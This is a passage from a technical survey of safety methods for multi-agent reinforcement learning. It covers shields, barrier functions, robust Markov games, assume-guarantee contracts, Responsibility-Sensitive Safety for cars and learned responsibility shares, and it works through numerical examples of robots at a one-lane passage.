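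The proof of safety has a gap here, because a shield that looks k steps ahead rules out violations only within those steps, and the agents may by then have reached a state from which no new shield can protect them. Suppose a robot is moving at four cells per step, can slow down by one cell per step, and has five free cells between it and an obstacle. Even if it brakes at once, it moves three cells, then two, and hits the obstacle on the third step. A shield that looks two steps ahead does not detect the collision. The proof therefore needs either a horizon long enough for every agent to stop or a condition that the agents end each horizon in a state known to be safe.

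In tests by Xiao and colleagues, teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents had no collisions when the dynamics were known. When a learned model replaced the known dynamics, the safety rate stayed above 90 per cent with 4 and 8 agents. If that rate is the share of time steps without a collision, collisions could still occur in up to one step in ten. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the model could undermine the guarantee.

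### Safe sets for continuous motion

Robots that move continuously have infinitely many states, so a program can't delete unsafe states one at a time. The continuous counterpart of a winning region is a *worst-case invariant set*, where the agent always has some action that keeps it in the set whatever the others do. The controlled invariant set in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* is less demanding because it assumes that the teammates follow a joint safety policy.

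A *barrier function* describes such a set by a number b(x) that is zero or positive inside it. The agent controls its own input $u_i$, the others control $u_{-i}$, and the agent must always be able to satisfy

$$\max_{u_i}\min_{u_{-i}}\ \frac{d}{dt}\,b(x)\;\ge\;-\kappa\,b(x),\qquad \kappa>0 .$$

The margin b may shrink, but the permitted rate falls to zero as b does. If the condition always holds, b(t) is at least $b(0)e^{-\kappa t}$ and never becomes negative.

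Suppose two robots face each other in a lane, and b is the gap between them minus a minimum distance of 1 metre. The safety condition lets b fall at a rate of at most κb, where κ is 1 per second. The first robot sets its own forward speed v, and the second can approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. In the worst case b falls at the rate v + 0.5, so the condition is v ≤ b − 0.5. When b is 2 metres, the first robot may drive at up to 1.5 metres per second. It must stop when b reaches 0.5 metres and reverse if the second robot comes closer. If a third robot blocks the way back, the first can't meet the condition, so it should not have entered the lane.

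Many multi-agent barrier methods require less room because they assume that the others will help. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, keep each pair of agents apart by a safety radius plus

$$\delta=d_0+\frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $d_0$ is a fixed margin, v is the speed at which the agents are closing and a is their braking capacity. For two agents, a is twice what each can achieve alone, because both are supposed to brake.

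Suppose the closing speed is 4 metres per second and each robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The second term is then 2 metres. If the other robot keeps driving at constant speed, the first needs 4 metres and has to end up reversing. If the other robot accelerates towards it at 2 metres per second squared, the closing speed never falls and no distance is enough. A margin based on shared braking is therefore unsafe beside a robot that may learn not to brake. (How agents should divide the avoidance effort is a matter of convention.)

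In this method, a learned planner gives each agent a short-term target, and a fixed controller removes the parts of each movement that would break a constraint. Each constraint has a *slack variable* that measures its unused margin. This variable changes more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it can't become negative. Guo and colleagues trained the planner with 3 agents and 3 obstacles, then tested it with up to 21 agents or obstacles. They report safety rates just short of perfect, so at least one assumption behind the guarantee presumably failed in the simulations.

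Other methods train a neural network to act as the barrier function or the controller. Guo and colleagues note that these methods achieve strong results but generally lack formal guarantees. The barrier condition has to hold in every state, but training tests it only in the states that the agents visit.

Xiao and colleagues also tested barrier functions from earlier work and found no collisions in tests with 4, 8 or 12 agents. In one task with 12 agents, the average reward was −138 with barrier functions and −129 with dynamic shields. The next table compares these tests with the conditions that the corresponding safety proofs require.

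| Method | Agents in tests | Measured safety | What a proof requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | 2 | No collisions | Correct model, all agents shielded |
| Factored shields | 2 and 4 | No collisions | Correct model, all agents shielded |
| Local shields split from a central one | 2 | No violations | Correct model, all agents shielded, same observations |
| Dynamic shields, known dynamics | 4, 8 and 12 | No collisions | Correct model, all agents shielded, sufficient look-ahead |
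| Dynamic shields, learned dynamics | 4 and 8 | Above 90 per cent | As above, so model errors void it |
| Controller with shared braking | Up to 21 | Nearly perfect | All agents brake as assumed |

### Robust Markov games

Suppose the designer knows only that the second robot can go or wait whenever the two robots meet at the passage. A shield that rules out every collision must then make the first robot wait forever. The budget of 0.1 instead lets the first robot go with probability 0.1. If both robots go with this probability, the expected cost is 0.01, which uses only a tenth of the budget.

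A *robust Markov game* offers a middle course by protecting each agent against a limited set of deviations. The designer starts with a *nominal model* and evaluates a joint policy π by the worst expected return over all transition rules near that model:

$$V_i^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\min_{P\in\mathcal U_i}V_i^{\pi,P}.$$

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) places the set $\mathcal U_i$ around agent i's induced transition rule, which averages over the other agents' policies. The actual rule may differ from this one by at most a radius $\sigma_i$ in total variation. The set therefore covers the combined effect of the other agents' deviations without assigning a separate deviation to each.

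Suppose the nominal q at the passage is 0.2, and we count a collision as a separate next state so that q affects the transitions. A radius of 0.1 covers any q up to 0.3 and permits p = 1/3. A radius of 0.8 covers every possible q and permits only p = 0.1. With the smaller radius, the guarantee lapses after ten updates if the second robot raises q by 0.01 per update. The designer could keep moving the set to follow the current q, but that requires observing q and limiting its next increase, as in the rule for slowly changing agents.

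Gai and Shi prove bounds on the number of samples needed to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium for these worst-case returns. With a simulator, their bound is of order $H^9d^3/\varepsilon^4$, where H is the number of steps per episode, d is the number of features describing each agent's problem and ε is the permitted error. Unlike some earlier bounds, this one does not grow with the number of joint actions, but the factor $H^9$ is already a billion for episodes of ten steps.

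Without such a simulator, the agents also have to collect data from perturbed versions of the environment, which could be dangerous for real robots. The theorems concern expected reward, not a separate safety limit.

### What the designer still has to know

A shield relies on assumptions about physics rather than about policies, and these can also be wrong. Melcer and colleagues report that several versions of their environment models contained "subtle but serious bugs" before they arrived at accurate ones. Alshiekh and colleagues solve a game that counts any event outside the model as a win for the agent, so the resulting shield offers no protection once such an event occurs.

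*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis) proposes a method that needs no model or safety rule in advance. But a shield learned from experience can't guarantee safety from the first episode.

The limits on the others' actions must cover everything they may become able to do. A software update that doubles the outsider's top speed raises the safe distance at the passage from three steps to five, and a shield built for the old speed would let the first robot go too early. Sensor errors also add to the distance required. If the first robot may overestimate the outsider's distance by one step, it needs a reading of at least four steps at the old speed.

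The system must also start inside the winning region. If a technician switches on the shield when the first robot has two steps left in the passage and the outsider is one step away, the outsider can force a violation whatever the shield does. The technician should wait until the passage is empty before switching it on.

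## Assume-guarantee contracts between learning agents

A shield that guards against everything the other agents could do often permits an agent few actions. It can permit more if the agents guarantee to avoid certain behaviour. An *assume-guarantee contract* is a set of these guarantees, where each agent keeps its own, assuming the others keep theirs. An agent then doesn't have to predict the others' policies, and all the agents can keep learning as long as every policy they try satisfies their guarantees.

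### Caps at the passage

Suppose the first robot at the passage promises to keep p at or below a cap c₁, and the second promises to keep q at or below c₂. The expected cost can then never exceed c₁c₂, so the contract is safe if c₁c₂ ≤ 0.1. Two equal caps of about 0.316 meet this condition, and so does a cap of 0.1 on the second robot with no cap on the first. In general, if agent i promises to choose its policy from a set $\Pi_i$, the contract keeps the team within budget if

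$$\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\in\Pi_n}J_c(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)\le d .$$

This condition doesn't limit how fast the robots learn or require them to see each other's policies. They stay within the budget however their policies change within the caps, even if a robot jumps between 0 and 0.316 at every update. The contract doesn't help the learners converge, because the induced environment still changes.

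Fixed caps leave some of the budget unused. If the second robot goes with probability 0.05, the first still can't go with probability above 0.316, so the expected cost is at most 0.016. But without a contract, each robot would have to stay at or below 0.1, and the expected cost would be at most 0.01.

The equal caps also work only if the robots choose independently, since robots that tend to go in the same meetings collide at a rate higher than the product of p and q. The contract that caps only the second robot doesn't need this assumption, because the robots can't collide more often than the second one goes.

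### Promises that rely on one another

Each robot can keep its cap whatever the other does, but in many problems an agent can keep a promise only if the others keep theirs. Computer scientists write ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ for the claim that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds. According to *Composing Specifications*, it is circular, and not always valid, to prove one such claim for each agent using the other agents' guarantees as the assumption, and then conclude that all the guarantees hold.

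Suppose two robots have contracts that each guarantee the robot will never be in a collision, assuming the other robot never is. A collision takes two robots, so if one is never in a collision, neither is the other. Each robot therefore satisfies its contract even if it always goes ahead instead of yielding. Both proofs are correct, but if both robots always go ahead, they collide every time they meet.

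Abadi and Lamport prevent this in *Conjoining Specifications* by requiring each guarantee to hold for at least one step longer than its assumption. The first robot must avoid a collision at the next step, knowing only that there has been none so far. A robot that always enters the passage can't guarantee that, but two robots can if one promises to stay out on odd-numbered steps and the other on even-numbered steps. If all the promises hold at the start and each lasts at least one step longer than the promises it relies on, none can be the first to fail.

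The argument works only for promises that fail at a definite moment. Suppose each robot promises to cross eventually if the other does, and each plans to wait until the other has crossed. Both promises hold, but neither robot ever moves. Neither robot breaks its promise at any particular step, so induction over steps can't reveal the problem. Methods that build shields from contracts cover only promises about what must never happen.

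### Promises in a fixed order

The simplest way to avoid circular reasoning is to order the agents, as Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling do in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Agent 1's shield must enforce its guarantee whatever the other agents do. Agent 2's shield may assume agent 1's guarantee, agent 3's may assume the first two, and so on. The safety proof follows the same order, so each step relies only on guarantees already proved.

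The main example is a line of ten cars. The front car moves at random, and each of the nine cars behind it must keep the gap to the car ahead between 0 and 200 metres. A car can't guarantee this by itself, because the car behind might hit it, and a damaged car stops and can no longer control the gap ahead. The chain of guarantees therefore starts with the last car, which guarantees that it won't hit the car in front of it. That car relies on this guarantee when it makes its own, and so on up the line.

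Each shield uses only the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, so its size doesn't grow with the number of cars. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for just three cars, but stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate ones took 3 seconds. With the full maximum gap of 200 metres, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine cars could use copies of it.

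Brorholt and colleagues also train the agents one at a time, which they call *cascading learning*. An agent starts training only after the agents that affect its observations have finished. In the line of cars, each car's observations depend on the car ahead, so training starts just behind the front car and moves backwards, opposite to the order of the promises. This works because the promises rule out rear-end collisions, through which a car could affect the one ahead. Each agent then sees the same distribution of observations in training as it will after deployment.

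Cascading learning removes nonstationarity by preventing the agents from learning at the same time. The shields don't depend on cascading learning, and would keep the cars safe even if all nine learned at once.

In tests, the shielded cars committed no violations. Cascading learning reduced the sum of the gaps over 100 seconds to 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random actions behind the same shields. A shielded learner that controlled all nine cars at once did only slightly better than random actions. MAPPO without a shield, but with a penalty of 1,600 for each unsafe step, reached a total of 16,854 in its best run by driving very close and risking a crash. Its total often exceeded 100,000 even at the end of training, mainly because of the penalties.

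The second example is a chemical plant with ten production units, each with a 50-litre tank. No tank may overflow, and the last two must never run empty, because they supply the plant's consumers. Unit 9's outside supplier can't cover the largest possible demand, so the unit can't guarantee this without help from the units that feed it. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to guarantee that its tank never runs empty, starting with the three at the head of the network. The shields took less than a second to compute. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a central learner behind the same shields and 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO agents.

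Brorholt and colleagues wrote these promises by hand and describe finding them as "an art". Some problems also have no suitable order for the agents to make their promises in. Suppose the first robot can stay out of a lane only while the second keeps a turning bay free, and the second can keep the bay free only while the first stays out of the lane. Neither can make its promise first, but together they can keep both promises if the lane is clear and the bay is free at the start.

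### Certifying all the promises at once

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli) allows such circles by checking a whole contract on a model of the joint system. In one task, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, passes through to a goal. The global rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Ordinary separate shields have to keep the runner out of the doorways, because a holder might step off its plate.

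1. A program generates candidate *obligations* for each agent. These are short temporal-logic formulas, built from basic statements about the state with operators such as "always" and "next". A contract consists of one obligation per agent. Here, each holder must stay on its plate until someone reaches the goal, and the runner's obligation is the global rule itself.
2. The program discards the contract unless its obligations together imply the global rule.
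3. It translates each obligation into an automaton with bad states, as for an ordinary shield.
4. It combines the model of the environment with all the automata. A combined state x consists of the environment's state and the current state of each automaton.
5. Starting from the set $W_0$ of all combined states, it repeatedly deletes those from which the agents can't be sure of keeping the contract:

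$$W_{k+1}=\Big\{x:\ \text{no automaton is in a bad state, and some } R^1\times\dots\times R^n \text{ keeps the next state in } W_k\Big\}.$$

Here $R^i$ is a non-empty set of actions for agent i, and every combination of actions from these sets must keep the next state in $W_k$. When no more states drop out, the program has reached a *fixed point*. It then chooses one such set for each agent in each remaining state. The chosen $R^i$ is agent i's *mask*, the list of actions its local shield allows in that state.

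The soundness theorem is that all the obligations and the global rule hold on every run if the initial state survives the deletions and every agent always acts within its mask. The proof is by induction over time, since the run starts in a surviving state and every permitted combination of actions leads to another surviving state. The proof doesn't depend on how the agents choose among their permitted actions, so they can all learn at once, by any method.

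The circularity is harmless because the program checks all the promises together in the joint model, rather than assuming one to prove another. But this model, like a central shield's, grows exponentially with the number of agents. The agents don't need to communicate while they act, but someone has to solve a central problem first, a step that Brorholt and colleagues avoid.

The masks can also be very narrow. A state is kept if it has even one safe joint action, since each agent's mask may contain only its part of that action. The agents then have no choice of action in that state.

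If several combinations of masks are safe, the program picks the one with larger masks and breaks ties by a fixed rule that ignores reward. In the earlier example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, only (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most from (1, 0). The program can let either agent choose freely and restrict the other to 0, and both options are the same size. The tie-break might restrict the first agent, which rules out (1, 0). An obligation that the second agent always choose 0 removes the tie and keeps (1, 0) available.

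### Choosing a contract during learning

Several contracts may pass the check, and the team's return can differ greatly between them. Adalat and colleagues treat the choice as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a return. The agents train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the program records their average return. It then multiplies all its stored totals by 0.95 and adds the new result. For each contract C, this gives a weighted number of blocks $N_C$ and a weighted sum of returns $S_C$. Once the program has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest value of

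$$\frac{S_C}{N_C}+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(1+\max\{1,\sum_{C'}N_{C'}\}\big)}{N_C}} .$$

The second term favours contracts with little recent data, and β sets how strongly. After 14 further blocks, a result has less than half its original weight. The program has to discount old returns because they come from policies that the agents no longer use.

All the contracts in this library have passed the check, so a bad choice can lower the reward but not compromise safety. A second theorem confirms this, provided the program switches contracts only between episodes. Suppose one contract keeps the second robot out of the passage and another keeps the first one out. If the program switched from one to the other while the first robot was inside, that robot would immediately violate the new contract.

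Suppose the best safe joint policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. A third theorem shows that if some contract in the library permits every action this policy takes, the best return available under the library equals the best safe return. This follows almost directly from the assumption, because every policy within a certified contract is safe. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the bandit will find the right contract or that the agents will learn the best policy under it.

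### Experiments with two and three agents

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 algorithms on six cooperative tasks, with three runs of a million steps each. The algorithms included unconstrained learners, learners with Lagrange multipliers, an independent version of constrained policy optimisation, learners behind ordinary shields, and two independent learners with contracts. The next table shows how many contracts the search considered, how many it certified, and the training time of IPPO, an independent learner, with and without a contract.

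| Task | Learning agents | Contracts considered | Certified | Stricter than the global rule | Hours, IPPO | Hours, IPPO with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors and plates | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Warehouse | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Reserved routes | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Trains on one track | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | 2 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Foraging | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
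| Line of cars | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

On the trains, foraging and car tasks, ordinary separate shields could enforce the global rule, but agents using contracts earned more reward and came close to a shielded learner that controlled all the agents. On the other three tasks, no ordinary separate shields could enforce the rule. In the warehouse, for example, a robot without a load must not stay in the way of one carrying a requested shelf, and whether it can comply depends on what both robots do in the same step.

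Adalat and colleagues report returns and violations as learning curves rather than final numbers. They base their claim that agents with contracts stay safe on the theorems, not the curves.

Contracts added at most about four minutes to IPPO's training time. This doesn't include building the library, the step that becomes much harder with more agents. No task had more than three learning agents. The line of cars had two, compared with nine in Brorholt and colleagues' experiments.

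The experiments are also a weak test of the bandit. In the door task, the bandit had only one contract to choose from. In the warehouse, none of the certified contracts was stricter than the global rule, so the advantage over separate shields came from checking the masks jointly rather than from promises beyond that rule.

### The model, the vocabulary and the masks

Like any shield, the masks protect only against events that the model includes. The soundness theorem therefore assumes a finite model that covers every possible next state and correctly records which statements are true in each.

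The program can find only contracts that can be expressed in the vocabulary the designer gives it. In the train task, the basic statements include whether one train has yielded properly to another, so the designer has already supplied much of the solution. Adalat and colleagues also limited obligations to a depth of two, which allows "always" in front of a basic statement but little more. If the library contains no good contract, the agents remain safe but may earn much less reward than the best safe policy.

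Each agent must also be able to work out its current mask from its own observations, and something must stop it from acting outside that mask. A designer who controls the whole team can build the masks into every robot's software. If another company controlled some of the robots, it would have to install compatible software and agree on which contract is in force.

### Promises to succeed with a given probability

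Some guarantees are about completing a task rather than avoiding harm. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) gives each subtask a time limit and a required probability of success. Any agent that meets these requirements can do the subtask, and the team can replace it with another that meets them without retraining the rest.

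An optimiser assigns subtasks to agents and sets the required success probabilities so that the team can reach its target with as little extra training as possible. The agents train, the program measures their success rates, and the optimiser runs again. In one task, agents that move like a chess king, knight and rook open gates so that the king can reach a throne. After about 0.94 million training steps, the king's estimated probabilities of success on two of its subtasks were still only 0.01 and 0.55, so the optimiser switched the team to a different route.

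On three other tasks, with five runs each, the teams succeeded in all final test episodes. In a small timing comparison, the competing methods needed 7 to 11 times as much training time.

Success probabilities multiply along a sequence, so a team that completes each of six subtasks with probability 0.99 completes all six with probability of only about 0.94. The individual estimates therefore have to be accurate, and Klukas and Neary state that theirs are not certified lower bounds. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials would establish a lower bound of only about 0.96 at 95 per cent confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality. The contract also requires the probability to hold from the worst possible starting state, not just on average.

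The framework avoids most of the difficulties of simultaneous learning because only the agents assigned to the current subtask act, and the theory assumes that idle agents don't interfere with them. Two robots that approach the passage at the same time violate this assumption.

Contracts can also cover rules that a system satisfies to varying degrees. *Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) proposes such contracts and reports that they make formal verification more scalable.

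### When an agent breaks its promise

When an agent breaks its promise, the guarantees that relied on that promise no longer hold. In an ordered contract, only later agents relied on it. If the fifth car from the rear breaks its promise, the four cars behind it keep their guarantees, but the cars ahead lose theirs. In a circular contract, every agent may have relied on every other, so one breach can invalidate the whole proof.

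The wording of the contract determines who is at fault. Suppose each robot agrees to keep its promise if the other does, and we judge this over the whole run. As Abadi and Lamport point out, a system could then break its guarantee first and still satisfy the specification, because its environment broke the assumption later. Under their stronger rule, the system is at fault if it fails while the assumption still holds, or at the first step where it doesn't.

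A breach of a cap can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose both robots promised to go with probability at most 0.316, but the second now goes with probability 0.5. With the same rate of false alarms as in the example of a sudden jump in q, a sequential test needs roughly 130 meetings to detect the change. If the first robot stays at its cap, the two collide about 20 times in those meetings, which exceeds the budget of 13. A promise never to take a certain action is easier to monitor because the automaton enters a bad state at the first breach, though that breach may also be the first collision.

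After a breach, the agents may be in a state for which the contract provides no masks, so they need a fallback. A shield that allows for any behaviour can serve as one, but only if the agents are still in its winning region. Suppose again that the first robot takes two time steps to cross, and the second can move one step closer per time step. If the second promises not to enter while the first is inside, the first can go when the second is only one step away. If the second then breaks its promise, they collide before any fallback can help. To be safe after a breach, the first robot must wait until the second is at least three steps away, just as it would without the promise.

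A promise can still help the robots make progress. With a shield alone, the second robot can block the first forever by staying two steps from the passage. Suppose the second robot promises to stop three steps away whenever the first wants to cross. If it keeps the promise, the first can cross. If the second robot comes closer before the first has entered, the first waits. If it comes closer afterwards, the first still has time to get out, so a broken promise can delay the first robot but never causes a collision.

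The agents can also revise the contract. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for a single agent whose shield relies on assumptions about its environment. Another agent's promise is such an assumption. When a run-time checker detects a violation, a program weakens the assumptions as little as possible, sometimes weakens the guarantees too, and computes a new shield. The changes are written as readable rules, so a person can inspect them.

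The method worked well in the video game Seaquest, but repairs can become slow if the rules are complicated or violations are frequent. A co-learner that keeps finding new ways to violate its guarantees could trigger repeated repairs, each starting only after a breach.

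## Conventions that fix which agent must give way

An assume-guarantee contract binds only agents whose owners have agreed to it, and a robot can't negotiate with every outsider it meets. Road users don't need to negotiate because public rules already divide the duty to avoid a collision. At the one-lane passage, the rule might be that the robot coming from the north goes first. When two robots arrive together, both can see which one is coming from the north, so that one goes, the other waits, and the expected cost is zero. The rule links their choices as a shared signal would, without anyone having to send one. It also fixes one of the passage's many equilibria before the robots first meet. If each robot comes from the north about half the time, neither always has to wait.

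### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known formal version of such rules is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. The paper describing it, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), begins with a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway. The car can't stop its neighbours from driving into it, so no rule for that car alone can rule out every crash. RSS is instead meant to ensure that a car never causes one. It formalises the legal duty of care, starting from five everyday principles, such as not hitting the car in front and not cutting in recklessly.

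For two cars in one lane, the duty falls on the car behind. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it starts to brake, may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_r$. It assumes that the front car never brakes harder than $b_f$. The safe distance is

$$d_{\min}=\max\Big\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\Big\}.$$

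Suppose both cars drive at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, $b_r$ = 4 and $b_f$ = 8 metres per second squared. In the worst case, the rear car travels 20 + 1 = 21 metres while accelerating to 22 metres per second, then brakes and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops after 25 metres, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

When the distance falls below this value, the rear car must make the *proper response*. It may do anything during the response time except accelerate faster than $a$. It must then brake at $b_r$ or harder until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the distance is safe. The front car must not brake harder than $b_f$.

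The proof that the rear car never hits the front one uses induction over stretches of time. Each stretch starts at a safe distance, and the cars can't collide unless the gap first shrinks to $d_{\min}$. When it does, the rear car begins the proper response. Because $b_r$ is smaller than $b_f$, the gap in the worst case is narrowest either when the response begins or when both cars have stopped, and the formula keeps it from closing at either point. The stretch ends when the distance is safe again, and the same argument covers the next one.

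When several other cars are nearby, a car computes its proper response to each one separately and applies the strictest limit on its acceleration. These limits never conflict, because the rule never requires a car to speed up for a car approaching from behind. If it did, a car might have to accelerate for the one behind and brake for the one ahead at the same time.

When two cars meet head-on in one lane, both must brake. With the same numbers and $b_r$ = 4 for both, each needs 81.5 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 163 metres. RSS requires harder braking from a car on the wrong side of the road. At junctions, a car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other car's route. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that "right of way is given, not taken", so a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction if there is room to do so.

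A proof shows that no collisions occur if all road users follow the full set of rules. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies and tests the rules, with separate models for cars travelling in the same direction and in opposite directions.

### Splitting one correction between two agents

Two robots driving towards each other can also avoid a collision by both moving aside, but a convention must then fix how far each one moves. In *reciprocal collision avoidance*, each robot works out the smallest change in their relative velocity that would let them pass, and makes half of it. If they need a relative sideways speed of 0.6 metres per second, each moves aside at 0.3. If each made the whole correction, both would find the way clear, turn back and have to swerve again. If one robot ignores the rule, the other's half is not enough, and it has to make up the rest in later steps as the distance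 shrinks.

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, divide a barrier condition in a similar way, but the shares may be unequal and may depend on the situation. Take again two robots facing each other in a lane, where b is the gap minus a minimum distance of 1 metre and may shrink at a rate of at most b per second. If robot i drives forward at speed $v_i$, its share of the condition is

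$$v_i\le\tfrac12\,b-\gamma_i,\qquad\text{where}\qquad \gamma_1+\gamma_2\ge0 .$$

A positive $\gamma_i$ gives robot i more than half of the responsibility, and a negative one gives it less. Adding the two conditions gives $v_1+v_2\le b$, so b never becomes negative. The proof requires the adjustments to sum to at least zero, but the robots don't have to know each other's policies.

Suppose two companies each conclude that the other company's robot carries the larger share, and both set their own γ to −0.2. When b is zero, each robot may still drive forward at 0.2 metres per second. If they start with b = 2 and drive as fast as their conditions allow, they come closer than the minimum distance after about 1.8 seconds, and the gap shrinks towards 0.6 metres. Each robot obeys its own constraint throughout, so testing either company's software alone would reveal no fault.

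Shares that add up to the required total can also fail because a robot can't carry out its part. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) criticises equal shares for this reason and limits each robot's share to what it can deliver. For example, if two robots must accelerate apart at 3 metres per second squared in total and one can manage only 1, an equal split fails because it requires 1.5 from each. A split of 1 and 2 works if the other robot can manage 2.

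Another option is to make one agent in each pair responsible for the whole constraint, as in *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026). The safety theorem then requires the responsible agent to have a valid bound on what its neighbour will do, and a neighbour that learns to accelerate harder can invalidate that bound. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction to assign responsibility among cooperating agents, so it doesn't cover agents outside that group.

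### Shares learned from human drivers

Cosner and colleagues estimated the shares from recordings of traffic in Boston. They trained a neural network to output γ from an image of the scene and the relative positions and speeds of two vehicles. The network gave more responsibility to a car behind than to the car in front, and more to a car stopped at an intersection than to the car crossing it.

They then added an unwanted acceleration of 1 metre per second squared to a simulated driver's actions and used the learned constraint to filter the result. In 120 ten-second scenarios, they compared the learned shares with an even split and with a constraint that guards against anything the other cars might do.

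| Measure | Worst-case constraint | Even split | Learned shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.833% | 2.50% | 0.833% |
| Violations of the constraint in recorded human driving | 43.99% | 8.13% | 9.51% |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290.21 | 309.21 | 307.84 |

With the learned shares, the car was as safe as under the worst-case constraint and travelled about 6 per cent further. But if the safety figures count scenarios, 0.833 per cent of 120 is one scenario and 2.5 per cent is three, and a difference of two is too small to show that learned shares are safer than an even split. There is stronger evidence that guarding against everything makes driving unnatural, since the worst-case constraint conflicts with 44 per cent of the human data.

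The safety theorem doesn't cover this experiment because it requires every agent to obey its share, and the surrounding traffic didn't have to. Training penalises shares that sum to less than zero but doesn't rule them out, and the filter loosens its constraints when it can't satisfy them all.

The recordings also can't show whether a driver held back out of duty or preference. Cosner and colleagues handle this by choosing the largest shares that fit the data, so a driver who was in no hurry appears responsible but may not hold back on a busier day. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) looks for a more interpretable model of how behaviour depends on shares, and *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) makes the shares probabilistic. In either case, a share estimated from past behaviour can go out of date if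 drivers learn that robots yield to them.

### Learners held to the rule

As with contracts, the RSS proof lets all the cars keep learning, as long as something enforces the limits on acceleration and braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes one way to do this, the *simplex architecture*. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, drives while the RSS distance is safe. A monitor checks the distance and, when it is about to become unsafe, hands control to a simple controller, which makes the proper response. The monitor hands control back once the distance is safe again. The proof depends only on the monitor and the simple controller, so nobody has to verify the learned one.

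This matters more for a car that keeps learning than for one with fixed software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and that any software change would require starting again. Each learning update would therefore restart the test. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because a simulator that correctly predicts the effects of one policy may not include human reactions to the odd behaviour of the next. The RSS proof, by contrast, carries over from one update to the next.

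The monitor also has to enforce the front car's duties. Suppose a car learns that braking at 10 metres per second squared, instead of the agreed 8, saves it time at junctions. It then stops after 20 metres instead of 25. A car that is 56.5 metres behind and brakes no harder than the rule requires will hit it at about 6 metres per second.

### Learning to exploit those that yield

An agent that isn't held to the rule has an incentive to break it, and the incentive grows as others comply. Suppose a learner at the passage earns 1 for going and loses 5 in a collision. A share f of the robots it meets always yield, and the rest never do. Always going then earns, on average,

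$$1-5\,(1-f),$$

which is better than waiting whenever f is above 0.8. At f = 0.85, the learner collides in 15 per cent of meetings, which exceeds the budget of 0.1, and still earns 0.25 per meeting. A collision penalty of 10 would remove this incentive. But if every other robot yields, the learner never collides, so no finite penalty can teach it to wait. Two learners that have each trained among yielding robots collide every time they meet.

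Designers of training environments already try to keep robots from learning to rely on others to give way. In the simulator used in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), a robot crosses a 12-by-12-metre room among 20 simulated people. The people avoid one another but ignore the robot, so it can't learn to push through by expecting them to move. But since nobody ever gives way to it, the robot also can't learn to take part in a convention for who gives way.

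A yielding agent can also deter exploitation by punishing it. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) computes a policy that punishes the other player enough to change its behaviour while harming the punisher as little as possible, assuming the other player responds in its own best interest. In an experiment with human drivers and a virtual self-driving car, this policy discouraged the drivers from bullying the car. The punishment must still stay within the cost budget. A robot that punishes a bully by refusing to yield risks a collision, whereas blocking the entrance to the passage from a safe distance only delays the two robots.

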